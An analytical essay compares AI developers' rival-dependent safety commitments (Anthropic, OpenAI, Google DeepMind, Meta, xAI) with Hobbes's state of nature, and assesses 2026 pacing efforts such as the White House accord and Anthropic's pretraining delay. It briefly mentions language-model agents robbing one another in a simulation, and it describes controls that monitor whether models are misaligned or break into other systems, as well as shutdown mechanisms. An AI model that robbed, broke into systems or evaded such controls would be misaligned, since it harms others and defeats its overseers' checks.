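Writers have applied Hobbes to AI systems more readily than to the companies that build them. *Escaping the State of Nature* (2019) uses his theory to study why learning agents fall into cycles of defection in games such as the prisoner's dilemma. *Artificial Leviathan* (2024) simulates agents, run by language models, that compete for food and land and often rob one another. It treats the state of nature as over once all the agents obey a single sovereign, directly or through others. These agents start with no authority above them, so the simulation is weak evidence about companies, which are already subject to laws.

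Scholars of international relations have also compared states to firms. *State of nature versus states as firms* examines Kenneth Waltz's version of this comparison in *Theory of International Politics* (1979). Waltz thought states resemble firms only to the extent that the market leaves firms to help themselves. The extent to which AI developers are left to help themselves depends on which restraint we have in mind.

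The state-of-nature description is most convincing when applied to the speed of training. No authority can make all developers keep to one pace, and antitrust law may prevent the American ones from agreeing on one. Anthropic made a similar point in a statement of 4 June 2026, which the Internet Governance Project's *Anthropic tries to revive the AI pause* (2026) quotes and criticises. The company wrote that without "a global coordination mechanism", companies and governments would have to make hard decisions about safety under competitive and geopolitical pressure.

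The governments above these companies may also be less powerful than they look. Just Security argues that the US government has come to depend on Anthropic while openly at odds with it. Hobbes had a similar worry in chapter 29, where he calls corporations "lesser Commonwealths in the bowels of a greater" and compares them to worms. A government might hesitate to punish a company whose models its own agencies needed, but it can still control such a company. Axios reports that the Trump administration had largely resisted binding regulation, but took on an unprecedented role as the industry's gatekeeper after Anthropic disclosed in April 2026 what its Mythos model could do.

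On the other hand, developers have almost everything that Hobbes says people lack in the state of nature. They have industry, large buildings and property that others mostly respect, and they can sue one another. When American developers complain that nobody controls the pace of AI, they usually mean that the law is silent on it, and their government could set a pace for all of them next year. American and Chinese developers have no common government that could do this, so Hobbes's comparison with kings fits them much better.

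Beitz raises a further difficulty, which applies even where there is no common power. Hobbes excuses individuals because they have a right to preserve their lives. Beitz thought it unclear what a state's right to preserve itself would involve, or what could justify it, since a state is more than a collection of people. A company has a weaker claim than a state, because it can fail without anyone dying. A developer would have a better argument if it could show that a reckless rival would endanger people's lives by winning, but it would also have to explain why racing against that rival would make those people safer.

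## Company policies that depend on what rivals do

No law limits how fast developers may train their models, so developers have mostly written their own rules about when to hold back. Since 2018, several have also stated how their rivals' conduct would change those rules.

These provisions mostly take one of two forms. An escape clause lets a developer lower its safeguards if rivals go ahead without comparable ones. A competitor-contingent commitment is a promise of restraint that takes effect only if stated facts about rivals hold. If Ben announces that he will leave his barn unlocked unless his neighbours start stealing, he has included an escape clause. If he announces that he will unlock it once they have all stopped stealing, he has made a competitor-contingent commitment. Under either policy, he leaves the barn unlocked among honest neighbours and locks it among thieves. But when he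 can't tell whether his neighbours steal, he leaves it unlocked under the first policy and locked under the second.

### OpenAI's offer to stop competing

In its charter of April 2018, OpenAI made an early and unusually generous promise to stop competing with any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building artificial general intelligence (AGI) before it did, and to start helping that project. AGI is, roughly, AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work. OpenAI was worried that the last stage of AGI development would become a race with no time for safety precautions. It left the details to case-by-case agreements, but suggested that a typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

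OpenAI would have to judge for itself whether a rival was safety-conscious and how close it was to AGI. Companies that compete for the same customers and staff are unlikely to judge each other so favorably. Anthropic, which former OpenAI employees founded, presents itself as a safety-conscious project and had the top-ranked model in November 2026, but OpenAI was still competing with it. This does not prove that OpenAI broke its promise, because OpenAI may doubt that Anthropic meets either condition. The promise also seems to assume that one project will be clearly ahead, and it is hard to apply when several are close.

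### Anthropic's escape clauses of 2023 and 2024

Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. As GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains, the policy defined levels of capability and the safeguards each level required. Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level.

The 2023 policy made an exception for an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state or other clearly bad actor developing AI so recklessly that it was likely to cause a global catastrophe soon. If AI would help in the defence, Anthropic could imagine substantially loosening its own restrictions. It would do so only in consultation with governments, and would make its case publicly as far as possible. An ordinary competitor with poor safeguards would not have counted as such an emergency.

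In October 2024 Anthropic adopted a broader clause. It said it might lower its required safeguards if another developer passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's capability thresholds without equivalent safeguards, and so posed a serious risk to the world. Its reason was that its own models would then add only a little to the risk. It promised that if it lowered its safeguards, it would acknowledge the overall level of risk from AI, including its own systems, and invest significantly in persuading the US government to regulate.

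Anthropic had also changed its reason for loosening its safeguards. In 2023 it would have loosened them to help prevent a catastrophe, much as Ben might pick up his cudgel when raiders come. In 2024 it would have loosened them because keeping them would no longer achieve much, which is more like Ben letting his cattle foul a stream because Ann's cattle have already fouled it. Hobbes excuses people from acting on a law when keeping it would endanger them, but the 2024 reason would apply even to a developer that was in no danger.

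These clauses were exceptions to a strict rule. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which took effect in May 2025, allowed the company to deploy a model that had passed a capability threshold only after implementing the safeguards for that threshold.

### OpenAI's conditions for lowering safeguards

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 sets safeguards for models that could cause severe harm in areas such as biological weapons and cyberattacks. If another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may adjust its own requirements for the same kind of risk. It attaches four conditions:

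- OpenAI must rigorously confirm that the release has happened and changed the risks.
- It must judge that the adjustment does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
- It must acknowledge the adjustment publicly.
- It must keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and share information to support that claim.

This clause is more careful than Anthropic's of 2024. Anthropic could have acted on a forecast that a rival was about to pass a threshold, whereas OpenAI promises to confirm what has happened. OpenAI also limits how far it can lower its safeguards. Suppose its safeguards block 95% of dangerous requests and the rival's block 40%. OpenAI could not go down to 40%, and could go down to 60% only if it judged that the change would not make severe harm more likely. That might be true if everyone who wanted such help could already get it from the rival.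 It would be harder to believe if OpenAI's model was more capable or had many more users.

The condition about overall risk is weaker when several developers rely on it. Suppose a rival's release creates a 10% chance of a disaster, and four other developers each add half a percentage point by relaxing their safeguards. Each can call its own contribution small, but together they raise the chance to 12%.

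### Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI and Chinese companies

Developers revise these documents often, so the descriptions here apply only to the dated versions. The condition in Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of February 2025 is broader and vaguer than the escape clauses of either American rival. Google DeepMind argues that some safeguards do much less good if only one company adopts them, and warns that its own adoption of the framework may depend on whether others adopt similar measures. It does not say how many others would have to do so, or what evidence it would need. This condition resembles Hobbes's second law of nature, which also depends on what others are willing to do and leaves the same questions open.

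Meta's Frontier AI Framework of February 2025 also depends on what rivals do, though less obviously. Its most serious threshold applies to a model that would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario. If a competitor has already released a system that enables the same scenario, Meta's model may no longer uniquely enable it. Meta could therefore release a model it would otherwise have held back, without lowering a safeguard or announcing an exception.

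xAI's Risk Management Framework of August 2025 appears to have no such provision. It sets numerical limits for xAI's own models, such as answering fewer than 1 in 20 restricted queries. The lack of an escape clause doesn't make these limits any firmer, since xAI can revise them whenever it likes.

In December 2024, 17 companies in China, including DeepSeek, signed industry safety commitments. Their promises included testing their models for weaknesses and protecting data. These are general good practices, not thresholds at which a company must stop, so an escape clause would release the companies from little.

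### Anthropic's version 3

Anthropic rewrote its policy on 24 February 2026. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* separates what the company plans to do regardless of what others do from what it recommends for the whole industry. The company says of these recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

Anthropic's plans for itself can differ greatly from what it recommends for the industry. For AI that greatly accelerates AI research, it plans to log all critical development work and search the logs for threats, pursue ambitious security research, and publish reports on the risks. It recommends that developers across the industry make a strong argument that their models will not make a catastrophe significantly more likely, even if top-tier states try to misuse or steal them. Anthropic thinks it can carry out its own plan alone, but it doesn't promise to meet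 the recommended standard alone.

The recommendations distinguish between rivals in a way Hobbes might have approved of. Developers that belong to a credible industry-wide safety regime would not have to protect their models from theft by one another, but they would still have to protect them from everyone outside it. Similarly, Ben might stop locking his barn against neighbours who had joined a truce he trusted, but still keep everyone else out.

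What Anthropic promises about rivals is in Appendix A. Its wording has changed little since February, and the July edition, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), was still the latest when Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, discussed it on 6 November. The appendix describes three scenarios:

- **Anthropic in the lead.** Anthropic has a "highly capable" model or will have one imminently, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. It will then require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, and will delay development and deployment as needed until it has that argument or no longer believes that its lead is significant.
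- **Competitors have strong safety measures.** Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with a highly capable model, or about to have one, can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. It will then match or exceed their overall reduction of risk, and will delay as needed until it can.
- **General upleveling.** Anthropic has strong evidence that a competitor has adopted a significantly better safeguard, which Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost. It will then make a significant effort to match it, but will not necessarily delay anything.

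Only the first two scenarios commit Anthropic to delay, and both depend on the meaning of "highly capable". A model is highly capable if Anthropic concludes that it crosses the policy's threshold for automated AI research. In February, the test was whether a model could compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one. By July, Anthropic had replaced this with two alternative tests. The first is met if its models could do the work of all its research scientists and engineers at competitive cost. The second is met if AI progress has doubled in speed, or Anthropic expects it to, plausibly in large part because of automation. The second test also requires that the trend seem likely to bring even greater acceleration.

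In Anthropic's example, a normal year multiplies the effective resources behind a model by 9, so a year at double speed would multiply them by 81. The July revision also excludes a case in which AI tools keep overall progress steady while other sources of progress slow down. These changes fit the threshold's purpose, which is to detect the start of rapid self-improvement. But each revision of the definition also changes when Anthropic's promises about rivals apply.

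On 2 April 2026, in version 3.1, Anthropic added that it might hold back in other cases too. Under the current wording, it "would strongly consider pausing" to improve safety even where no scenario applies. Anthropic called this mostly a clarification, which seems fair, since nothing had prevented it from pausing before and the addition commits it only to considering a pause. The addition makes it harder to read Appendix A as permission to proceed in every situation the appendix leaves out.

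Part of the 2024 escape clause survives elsewhere in the policy as a rule about Anthropic's published risk reports. If the risk from the industry is high and Anthropic justifies going ahead partly because rivals' systems pose risks anyway, it must compare its safeguards with theirs, explain the benefits of continuing, and describe its efforts to bring about regulation. If this argument plays a major role in the decision, both the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must approve the report. However, the founders and employees together can overrule the trust, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

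The table compares the clauses. Where it has "not stated", the developer left the matter to its own discretion.

| Clause | Trigger | Evidence required | Who judges | Duty to announce | Safeguards that remain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2018 | A safety-conscious project comes close to AGI first | Not stated; a better-than-even chance within two years is an example | OpenAI, with details by agreement | Not stated | OpenAI stops competing and helps |
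| Anthropic, 2023 | Extreme emergency, such as a reckless rogue state | A compelling case | Anthropic, consulting governments | Make the case public as far as possible | Not stated |
| Anthropic, 2024 | Another developer passes a threshold, or is about to, without equivalent safeguards | Not stated | Anthropic | Acknowledge the overall risk and press for regulation | Not stated |
| OpenAI, 2025 | Another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards | Rigorous confirmation | OpenAI | Acknowledge the adjustment | More protective than the rival's |
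| Google DeepMind, 2025 | Others do not adopt similar measures | Not stated | Google DeepMind | Not stated | Not stated |
| Anthropic, 2026: in the lead | No competitor will soon have a highly capable model | Clear evidence | Anthropic | Not stated in the clause | Delay until risk is contained or the lead is gone |
| Anthropic, 2026: strong safety measures | All competitors with such models can show that risk is contained | Strong evidence | Anthropic | Not stated in the clause | Match or exceed theirs; delay until then |
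| Anthropic, 2026: upleveling | A competitor has a better safeguard that Anthropic could afford | Strong evidence | Anthropic | Not stated in the clause | A significant effort to match; no promised delay |

### The reversed default

Williams and Freund point out in GovAI's analysis that Anthropic has reversed its default. Before 2026, it promised strong safeguards but could weaken them if rivals lagged behind. Now it promises weaker ones and will strengthen them if rivals match the higher standard.

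The reversal matters mainly when Anthropic is unsure what its rivals are doing. If it knew they were careful, it would keep high safeguards under either version, and if it knew they were reckless, it could have lower safeguards under either. Suppose it thinks there is an even chance that a rival's new model has adequate protection. Under the 2024 clause, Anthropic would have had trouble arguing that the rival had passed a threshold without equivalent safeguards, so the high requirements would have stayed in place. Under Appendix A, an even chance is not strong evidence that the rival is careful, so Anthropic has no duty to delay.

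The word "all" makes this difference larger. Suppose three rivals are close to having highly capable models, and Anthropic is 90% sure that each of them can contain the risks. If these judgments are independent, it can be only about 73% sure that all three can. With five rivals, the figure falls to about 59%. The scenario doesn't apply if even one developer anywhere in the world is careless.

The evidence may also be hard to get. Anthropic let METR study how much AI was speeding up the company's research, but before publication Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* quotes Anthropic's explanation that it was removing "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". The precaution is sensible, but Anthropic's rivals have the same reason to hide evidence from Anthropic.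 Appendix A concedes that in many cases Anthropic will not know enough to tell whether a scenario applies.

The appendix makes no firm promise of delay when several developers are closely matched and at least one of them is careless or secretive. Anthropic is probably in this situation. Because restraint would require sacrifice here, a promise covering it would have been more valuable to everyone else.

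The scenario in which Anthropic leads deserves more credit because it requires Anthropic to hold back alone, without any sign that others will follow. A company with a one-year lead could spend several months on safety and still be ahead, so the requirement fits Beitz's suggestion that parties much stronger than the rest may have a duty to take risks for peace. But the requirement ends when Anthropic no longer believes its lead is significant, and the delay itself would shrink that lead.

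### What Anthropic activated in November 2026

Shortly before Anthropic's shares began trading, news spread that the company had put part of its policy into effect. Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026), a Swedish summary of a Financial Times report, does not specify which part. Anthropic's filings with the US securities regulator make it fairly clear that it was the threshold for automated AI research.

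*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) traces the change through successive versions of Anthropic's prospectus. In one version, the company warned that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. In the amendment of 10 November, it said it had met the threshold, judging by what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress rather than by what it had observed from current ones. The day before, it had published an assessment concluding that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold. Zinner notes that both statements can be true, because the assessment is about a single model and the amendment is about where the company's research is going.

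Outsiders had already suspected that the threshold was close. Anthropic's August risk report put the acceleration at less than a factor of 2. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risks from the models of 15 July were low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. Zinner reports that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from Anthropic's private figures, although most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking the models had not crossed the threshold by then. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the study, concluded from the published version that the company was past the threshold by early November.

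Meeting the threshold triggers Anthropic's own plan for it, including the logging and the security research. It also requires an outside reviewer to examine any heavily redacted risk report that covers highly capable models. A delay is required only if one of the scenarios in Appendix A applies, and the passages of the filing that Zinner quotes don't mention any of them. Anthropic might say that it will "imminently" develop a highly capable model, which would satisfy half of the leading scenario. But that scenario also requires clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, and Anthropic's competitors are close behind. The training delay that Anthropic announced on 30 November was a separate, voluntary step.

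### Whether Hobbes would recognise a new fact

For Hobbes, suspicion voids a covenant only if the cause of the suspicion arises after the covenant was made. OpenAI's clause of April 2025 comes closest to meeting this requirement, because OpenAI would point to a particular act by a particular rival after checking that it had happened. OpenAI would be stricter with itself than Hobbes requires. He lets a party who has good reason to suspect the other not perform at all, while OpenAI would still have to do better than its rival.

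Anthropic's 2024 clause could also have met the requirement, even when it relied on a forecast. Hobbes accepts a new sign of someone's intent as well as a completed act, so evidence that a rival was about to pass a threshold without safeguards might have been enough. Google DeepMind's warning would be harder to defend in these terms, because a developer could invoke it on the general ground that others had not done as much, which everyone already knew in February 2025.

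Appendix A reverses the requirement. Anthropic is bound to delay only once there is a new fact, such as evidence of a clear lead or of careful rivals. Until then, its ordinary distrust of rivals is enough to leave it free. Hobbes has a similar rule for people who have made no covenant. The laws of nature bind their actions only when they have sufficient security. Anthropic used to promise restraint but reserve an excuse, and now it promises restraint once it has security.

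It is not clear that anything new happened to justify that move. Anthropic wrote that the world might be less safe if one developer paused while others went ahead without strong protections, but it added that this situation "has not yet arisen", although it looked likely enough to prepare for. Competition was not new either, since Anthropic had known about it in 2023. In announcing version 3, the company also cited slow progress on government regulation and the difficulty of meeting the highest security standards alone. These are better candidates for new facts, but neither is a sign that a particular rival has gone back on its word. If Anthropic's original promise to pause had been a covenant with its rivals, Hobbes would probably have held the company to it.

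But it was not a covenant with them, because no rival accepted the promise or gave anything in return. The same is true of OpenAI's charter, which mentions future agreements with a rival project but is not itself one. A competitor would have no more grounds to complain about version 3 than Ann would have if Ben had once told the whole valley that he never locked his barn, then started locking it.

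Anthropic's employees might have a better case, since Amodei says many of them joined because of some responsible practice. Suppose a recruit turned down another job because Anthropic had promised to pause when its safeguards fell short. He would be in much the same position as the runners in Hobbes's example of the prize, since he acted on the promise and Anthropic got his work. How far this helps him depends on what Anthropic told him about its freedom to change the policy.

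Commitments that depend on what competitors do could become more like a covenant if rivals published matching ones. But if two developers each promised to adopt strong safeguards once they had strong evidence that the other had done so, both could keep their word by waiting forever, as they could under Kavka's copper rule. Anthropic partly addresses this problem by stating that it intends to invest in demonstrations of safety that others can read and check. If it does, it could give a rival the evidence that the rival's promise required.

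It would also help if someone other than the promisor decided when a promise applied. Under both the escape clauses and Appendix A, the developer judges its own rivals, as people do in Hobbes's state of nature. Anthropic seems to agree that this is unsatisfactory and to want something like Hobbes's common power. It says in its policy that the best arrangement is probably for third parties to govern all the relevant developers and decide which safety arguments are adequate.

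### The dispute over version 3

Anthropic's main reason for the change was that the overall risk depends on what many developers do. It argues that if one developer pauses alone, those with the weakest protections set the pace, and the one that paused can no longer do safety research on advanced models. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told TIME that it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead", a remark that Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes without naming him. Semafor adds that the chief executive of Google DeepMind had recently expressed similar concerns.

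This argument is strong for a developer that is far behind, because the leaders would hardly notice if it stopped. It is weaker for Anthropic, since a leading company's progress is one of the reasons its rivals hurry. If Anthropic slowed down, its rivals might feel less pressure, or they might take its customers. Anthropic's policy describes the second possibility in some detail but does not cover the first.

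The argument is also in tension with Amodei's statement in November that he believes AI can be built safely, and that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop".

Version 3's reasoning implies that stopping in that case would leave AI development to less careful rivals and could make things worse. Amodei may think that some risks are too great for Anthropic to take, no matter what its rivals do. If so, the argument from competition has a limit, which Appendix A doesn't specify.

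Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic and advocated the changes, defends them in a personal post, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026). He expects some people to be upset that the company is no longer "binding ourselves to the mast". But he points out that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy, and that it had always said in the text that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not adhere to similar ones. He grants that it was easy to get a different impression.

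Another argument on his side is that a company that has promised to stop at a threshold has a motive to find that it hasn't reached it. That motive could distort the company's judgment when the evidence is close, as with a factor of 1.97 against a threshold of 2. Anthropic may find it easier to admit that it has met a threshold when the admission doesn't force it to stop. Its November 2026 filing fits this explanation, although a company selling shares also has legal reasons to disclose such things.

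Critics replied that people had relied on the old promise. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) says Anthropic is abandoning many commitments, including one not to move ahead if doing so would be dangerous. He asks to what extent the company broke promises and benefited from people's reactions to them. He also notes that Karnofsky was not at the company when it made the commitments. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of Karnofsky's post recalls that in almost every conversation on the subject, Anthropic employees called the policy an explicit commitment and told him to hold the company to it. Karnofsky's earlier report, *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction*, is also cited in that discussion as evidence that his view has changed.

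Karnofsky's reply works against the charge that Anthropic had no right to revise its policy, but less well against the charge that it misled people. If employees regularly told outsiders that the policy was a firm commitment, a warning in the text does not fully correct what they said. The warning was also narrower than the change. In 2024 Anthropic reserved the right to lower its safeguards if another developer created a serious risk by passing a threshold without equivalent safeguards. In 2026 it did not claim that this had happened, and instead used its general power to amend the policy.

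Hobbes might call this levity, his word for the fault of people who often promise and seldom give. He would not call it injustice towards rivals, since Anthropic had no covenant with them. Anthropic can change Appendix A in the same way. The chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy propose a revision, the board approves it after consulting the trust, and Anthropic may publish it on the day it takes effect. A rival deciding whether to rely on the appendix would have to allow for such a change. California's law may not require Anthropic to follow Appendix A even before any revision, because the company addresses the state's requirements in separate documents.

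Some critics doubt Anthropic's motives as well as its reliability. Techkoll reports that Max Tegmark, who chairs the Future of Life Institute, accuses the company's leaders of warning the public about uncontrollable systems while telling potential investors that self-improving AI is their competitive advantage. Mowshowitz similarly concludes from the October prospectus that Anthropic's core business plan is to have AI improve AI, and says the company tells investors that it will lose to its rivals if it fails. Neither critic shows that Anthropic's stated reasons for version 3 are insincere. But under Appendix A, Anthropic alone judges whether its rivals have left it any choice, and it has too much to gain from going ahead to judge that well.

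## Attempts in 2026 to give rivals assurance

Under Appendix A of its policy, Anthropic alone judges whether its rivals are careful enough to oblige it to hold back. Those rivals have little more evidence when they judge Anthropic. In the second half of 2026, employees, executives and heads of government tried to give developers better reasons to trust one another.

A doubting rival could learn more from some of these attempts than from others. Suppose Ben wants Ann to believe that he will keep his cattle out of her meadow. If he only tells her so, she has only his word. If he also lets her cousin lodge at his farm, she can check whether he keeps it. If he puts up a fence at his own expense before she has done anything for him, he has performed first. Hobbes would call the fence a free gift, since they have no covenant about the meadow, but it could still reassure Ann.

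### The employees' petition

In a 2026 petition, AI staff asked the US government to support work on tools for pacing automated AI research. The petition had 1,134 signatures when *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (Stan, 2026) reported on it on 28 July, and the total on its website, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), later reached 1,386. It gave rivals only words, because none of the signatories promises to slow anything down.

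The statement may still have been useful. John Schulman, chief scientist at the AI company Thinking Machines, wrote that he signed because it "helps establish common knowledge" that developers may need ways to coordinate. An OpenAI researcher who was privately worried about the pace of development could now see that senior people at Google and Anthropic were worried too, and they could see the same about OpenAI. This matters in an assurance game, where each side holds back only if it thinks the other wants to. Schulman added that he would like the companies to start designing coordination mechanisms voluntarily, before the government got involved.

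OpenAI endorsed the petition, and Altman said the company had helped to shape its wording, according to Axios. But OpenAI was vague about timing. Huxiu's *OpenAI、Anthropic超1100名员工联名，要求AI刹车* (2026), a Chinese account of the petition, quotes the company as saying that AI development might at some point speed up so much that the world would have to control its pace. Google's official account had not commented by 29 July, although a co-founder of Google DeepMind had signed. Two weeks earlier, Hassabis, Google DeepMind's chief executive, had proposed an American-led international body that could slow the whole industry if necessary.

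Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, opposed the petition on the day it appeared, arguing that preaching AI doom and centralising control was the more dangerous course. Yet Shengjia Zhao, the chief scientist of Meta AI, had signed it. Hobbes thinks an authorised representative can bind a company, but an employee does not become an authorised representative by signing a petition. A rival trying to predict Meta's conduct therefore had more reason to listen to Zuckerberg. Huxiu lists only OpenAI and Anthropic as companies endorsing the petition, not Elon Musk's xAI (also known as SpaceXAI).

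### Evaluators inside Anthropic

In September Amodei took up the petition's title in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. By pacing he meant that companies should take enough time to align and safeguard their models, and that outsiders should confirm that they do, not that companies should stop training. He thought a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, because models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers. He argued that even an extra year or two could now greatly reduce the risk.

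Amodei offered to admit embedded evaluators to Anthropic from an organisation such as METR, the only step he offered to take without waiting for anyone else. The evaluators would verify that Anthropic kept to its safety practices and commitments, report incidents, and help to assess both its training process and its finished models. Amodei called this the key step for verifying any promise about pace, and he wanted governments to require it of other developers.

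Outsiders could easily check whether Anthropic kept this promise, because they could see whether the evaluators had arrived. Amodei wrote in his second essay that the evaluators had started work by the end of November. Anthropic had then moved from promising to performing first, though it sacrificed fairly little, because it gave up some privacy but no speed.

Amodei left it to companies and governments to coordinate on the steps that would sacrifice speed, and noted that the law makes some of this coordination difficult without government support. Anthropic did not promise to take any of these steps on its own. The September essay offered only words about the pace of training, which is what a rival has most reason to worry about.

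Altman said publicly that safety work did not need to wait for an antitrust waiver. Before the end of the month, OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI had accepted some form of outside auditing by signing the White House accord. Amodei later said the accord advocated steps similar to his own. They are only loosely similar, since an auditor who tests a company's controls may see far less than an evaluator who works there every day.

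### The White House accord

President Donald Trump and six executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September. "Super intelligence" was his new name for AI, and he ordered federal agencies to adopt it the same day. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists the signatories as the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia, together with OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. They agreed that companies training frontier models should have four layers of control:

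- Internal controls to monitor what the models can do, how well aligned they are, and whether they break into other systems.
- An internal team to check that these controls work and that someone fixes the problems they reveal.
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator to assess the controls.
- An independent committee of the board to receive all the reports and make sure that the company acts on them.

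The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards, but they took on no new legal duties. Trump told reporters that the accord was morally binding and that AI firms should police themselves.

Hobbes would probably say that such a promise binds in conscience. He thinks people set up a sovereign largely so that promises will bind in action too, so he might have found it strange that the head of a government with power over all six companies witnessed their promises and declined to enforce them.

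It is also unclear to whom the executives made their promises. If they made them to one another, the accord resembles a covenant of mutual trust, and Google might withdraw if it learned that Meta did not intend to hire an auditor. If they made them to the president or the public, Meta's failure would not excuse Google. The second reading seems better, because none of the four layers depends on what rivals do, and most would protect a company even if its competitors lacked them.

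A rival would have trouble checking any of this. The outside auditor reports to the audited company's own board, so a competitor would learn of the findings only if the company published them or shared them at a regular meeting. When the executives signed the accord, it therefore gave rivals only words. A company could make its words verifiable by publishing its auditor's findings. None of the layers limits how fast anyone may train.

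The participants disagreed about how much they had settled. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Amodei called the accord only "a start" when speaking to reporters, while Trump's adviser David Sacks said the companies were now accepting responsibility for safety. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that Zuckerberg spoke about the need to build public confidence that the technology works as intended. Since he had opposed the petition in July, he seems willing to have Meta accept audits it arranges itself, but not mechanisms for slowing the industry down.

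### The Paris Call

Six weeks later the French president, Emmanuel Macron, hosted about 50 leaders, executives and researchers, many of them by video, to agree on the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, counts six countries and ten companies among the signatories. The list in Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) has nine countries and nine companies, adding Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom and omitting the Japanese company Sakana AI. Anadolu Ajansı's *Bazı ülkeler ve teknoloji şirketleri yapay zeka güvenliğine ilişkin bildiri imzaladı* reports that the declaration remained open to new signatories, which may explain some of the difference.

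The signatories agreed to publish the non-sensitive findings of their evaluations in a standard format and to build a public repository for them. Anyone could check whether they kept this part of the declaration, and rivals could use the results to compare models.

Other parts are looser. Developers promise to support evaluation by qualified independent evaluators "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", and in line with existing practices, so a company could turn away a particular evaluator and still say it had complied. The signatories commit to information sharing, reporting and early warning systems, but they only recognise the value of strengthening existing ways to report serious incidents and of exploring whether a new mechanism would help.

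Developers also promise mechanisms for shutting down models within their control, including during training and internal use. But this doesn't commit them to using the mechanisms, and they set no common level of risk at which anyone must stop. The French safety group CeSIA complained that the declaration lacks teeth, according to Stanciuc. Still, a rival may worry that a developer couldn't stop a dangerous model even if it wanted to, and a working shutdown mechanism would remove part of that worry.

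OpenAI and Anthropic signed the declaration. Google and Meta did not, and SpaceXAI appears on neither list of companies. The US Treasury secretary took part in the discussions, but neither the United States nor China signed. A refusal to sign shows little, since a company that stays out breaks no promise and might run the same tests anyway. But the declaration gave OpenAI and Anthropic no new assurance about three of their largest American competitors.

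### Six weeks without pretraining

On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from very large amounts of data. StanislavKrym (2026) quotes the passage in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*. Amodei wrote that the company wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. No incident prompted the decision. Lotz adds that Anthropic would extend the delay if necessary.

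The delay was a first performance in Hobbes's sense, because it had begun before Amodei announced it and he did not make it conditional on what any rival did.

He called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic is three months ahead of its nearest rival, six weeks is almost half its lead. But the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimates that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days, or about 6% of its length, because Anthropic's other research continues in the meantime (Lifland 2026, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*). The group thinks its model slightly underestimates the effect.

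The two claims could both be true, since Amodei compares the delay with the gaps between companies and Lifland is interested in how much time the world gains. A rival deciding whether to trust Anthropic needs to know how much the company gave up, because in Kydd's model of reassurance a first step is convincing only if an untrustworthy party would lose too much by imitating it.

Lifland's estimate is also relevant here, because if research goes on almost as before, Anthropic may catch up on much of the work when pretraining starts. The company also benefits from protecting its weights better, since they are its most valuable property and could otherwise be stolen. Even a developer that cared nothing for safety might have delayed for that reason. Amodei also announced the delay less than two weeks after Anthropic's shares began trading, when a reputation for prudence may have been valuable.

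However, delaying a model might lose Anthropic customers to rivals with newer ones, and only the company knows how many. Roger Dearnaley, commenting on StanislavKrym's post, says that Anthropic has taken other expensive steps, such as moving many researchers from improving capabilities to safety and alignment. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), judges the company's general record as mixed, since it sometimes accepts a near-term setback to do the right thing and sometimes does not.

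The delay therefore gives rivals some assurance, but probably not much, because a developer that intended to race could also have accepted it. Olle Häggström, who had earlier compared AI development to driving through fog near the Grand Canyon, is much harsher. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), he writes that he had understood Amodei to be proposing to slow from 90 km/h to 50, and that he should have written 85 instead of 50.

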